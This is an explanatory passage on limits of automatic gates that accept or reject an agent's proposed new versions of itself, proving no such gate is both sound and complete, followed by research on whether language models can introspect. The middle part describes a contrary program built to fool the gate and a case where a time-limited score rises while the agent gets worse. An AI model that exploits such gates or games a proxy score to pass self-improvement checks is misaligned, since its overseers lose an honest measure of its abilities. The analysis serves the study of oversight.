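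*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of testing in general. An agent proposes a new version of itself, and an automatic gate has to accept or reject it. Ideally the gate is sound, meaning that it accepts only better versions, and complete, meaning that it accepts every better version. The paper proves that no gate can be both if it must always give an answer and work for every possible program.

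In this argument, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input and 0 if it does anything else, including running forever. The old version scores 0. The new version runs a built-in copy of the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if the gate rejects. The new version is therefore an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that for a gate, this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They go further by considering a searcher, which only has to find one improvement in a series of proposals, if there is one. The searcher receives the code of the program that generates the proposals. But that program can include one proposal that is better than the old version only if the searcher doesn't choose it, and make all the others no better than the old version.

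Letting the gate use random coin tosses doesn't help either. If such a gate always finished and was wrong at most a third of the time on any input, one could simulate every possible series of tosses and take the more common answer. That would give a perfect gate without coin tosses, which the theorem rules out.

The proof assumes that programs may run for any length of time, that proposals may depend on the gate, and that the gate is fully automatic, so the theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person. The theorem also applies only to gates required to be both sound and complete. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and so is one that accepts only changes with a valid proof of improvement, like the Gödel machine. Moser and colleagues show that a gate requiring such proofs misses infinitely many real improvements. Proving that a new version is better may require proving that the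 old one would have run forever, which no proof system can do in every case.

A finite agent can set limits that avoid the impossibility. If the gate runs each program for at most $T$ steps, counts anything slower as a failure, and considers a fixed number of proposals, it can try them all and find any that improves the time-limited score. The contrary program no longer works, because the search takes more than $T$ steps, so a proposal that runs the search can't finish in time and scores 0.

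But the time-limited score can rise while the agent gets worse. Suppose an agent solves ten tasks correctly but takes slightly too long on each, so it scores 0. In each round, the new version solves one more task within the limit and gives up on another. After five rounds, the time-limited score has risen from 0 to 5, but the agent can solve only five tasks instead of ten. The gate's result was correct for the time-limited score in every round. For a finite agent, this seems a more serious problem than the impossibility theorem, because it can happen without a contrary program or unlimited running time. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing the agent with a larger time limit, which would reveal the loss.

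### Knowing one's behaviour without the code

By contrast, a large language model without tools can't read its parameters, but may still be able to report something about what it does. The evidence for this is mixed, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Binder and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and compared them with other models trained on the same data about that behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly in just under half of cases, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly in just under a third. Song and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's answers matched the probabilities it assigned to the sentences no better than they matched the probabilities other models assigned. A correct self-report may also rely on public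 evidence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a case in which a model correctly identified its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is, but another model could do this equally well from the same text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey tested access to internal states more directly by adding the pattern of activity for a concept to a running model and asking whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time, in conditions that Lindsey admits are unlike normal use. In the experiment in *Latent Introspection* (2026), the researchers removed the added pattern before asking the question, so the visible text was the same whether or not they had added one. Under some prompts, the answers still carried information about which concept they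 had added, though this doesn't show that the model has any general ability to monitor its own states.
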